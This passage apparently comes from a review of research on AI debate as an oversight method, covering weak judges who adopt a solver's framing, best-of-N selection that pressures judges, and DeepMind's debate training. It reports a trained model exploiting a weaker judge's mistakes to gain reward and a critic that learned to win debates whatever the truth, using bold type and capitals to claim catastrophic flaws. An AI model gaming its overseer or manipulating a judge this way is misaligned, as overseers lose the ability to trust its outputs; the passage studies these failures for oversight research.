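In one puzzle, the solver said that the answer consisted of four quadrants, each a copy or mirror image of the input. The judge compared several rows with this description and found that they matched, but the solution had 165 wrong cells. The four-quadrant rule failed on the puzzle's third example, and the judge didn't test it there. The facts the judge checked were correct, but it wrongly inferred from them that the solution was right. A judge asked separately about that inference might have noticed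 the mistake, though Elasky and colleagues didn't test this.

Of the wrong code solutions that Qwen3.5-35B accepted, it accepted between 9% and 51% because it adopted the solver's framing. The two weakest judges mostly took shortcuts, such as repeating a debater's claim as if they had verified it. In one debate, the program printed 4 for the input 0, but the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to this input but misreported the output. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly answered that the program had a special rule for 0. The critic had narrowed the dispute to one input, so running the program once would have settled it.

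A language model, Claude Opus, classified the judges' behaviour, and no person has checked its labels. The figures for independent checking also leave out the verdicts that judges got wrong. In an updated post from June, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported that Qwen3.5-35B's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, which explains some of the gap. But the authors think the judges were probably often accepting the critic's view without checking it, which fits poorly with the high rates of checking in the table.

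One reader of the post objected that this wasn't really an adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree. The objection is fair, so the results are best read as evidence about independent criticism. The judges also gained almost nothing from argument after the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings where the critic helped, their verdicts at that point matched their verdicts after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Neither debater had to break a solution into subclaims, so the later rounds didn't narrow the dispute in the way the theoretical models require.

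### Choosing the answers that judges like

A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may be less accurate on answers selected to persuade it. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment studied this without training any models. It generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, then calculated what would happen if a debater drew several options at random and used the one that worked best on the judge.

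This is called best-of-*N* selection. If there are *N* options and one has rank *r*, where *N* is the best rank, the chance of choosing it after *n* draws is

(*r*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 50 options, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being chosen after one draw and an 18% chance after ten. More draws therefore put more pressure on the judge, because a solution it overrates is more likely to be chosen.

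The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. On programming problems with no critic, drawing more solutions made the judge more confident in them, but a smaller share were correct. Adding a critic stopped this, and letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy further. On grid puzzles, selecting among solutions improved accuracy even without a critic, and extra rounds improved it more. A test that gave the solver the same amount of additional text to think with, but no debate, found that the extra text didn't explain the gains on either task.

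More rounds therefore made the judge harder to fool on code, but not on the third set of problems, which asked for proofs in Lean. A critic helped there too, but when the solver could reply, the judge became more confident and the solutions became less accurate. Extra thinking helped more than debate. These problems also had the least need for a judge that can be persuaded, since Lean's kernel can check whether a proof is valid.

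Choosing the most effective criticisms made no clear difference on any of the three tasks. This could be because an ordinary criticism was already good enough, or because the experiment was too small to detect an effect. It covered 28 problems, and the judge gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first. The debaters couldn't think privately either, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. These debates didn't split problems into simpler subclaims, but Arcadia Alignment plans to study debates that do.

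Google DeepMind has tested debate in training, on a larger scale than Guan and Hou's attempt with small models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The critic was limited to 150 words because it otherwise learned to win almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Even with the limit, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post with the same title, the critic used bold type and capital letters to insist that solutions had catastrophic flaws. The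 judge ruled only on whether the final answer was correct, so the experiment bears only indirectly on checking individual steps. A tight word limit could also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error in a step.
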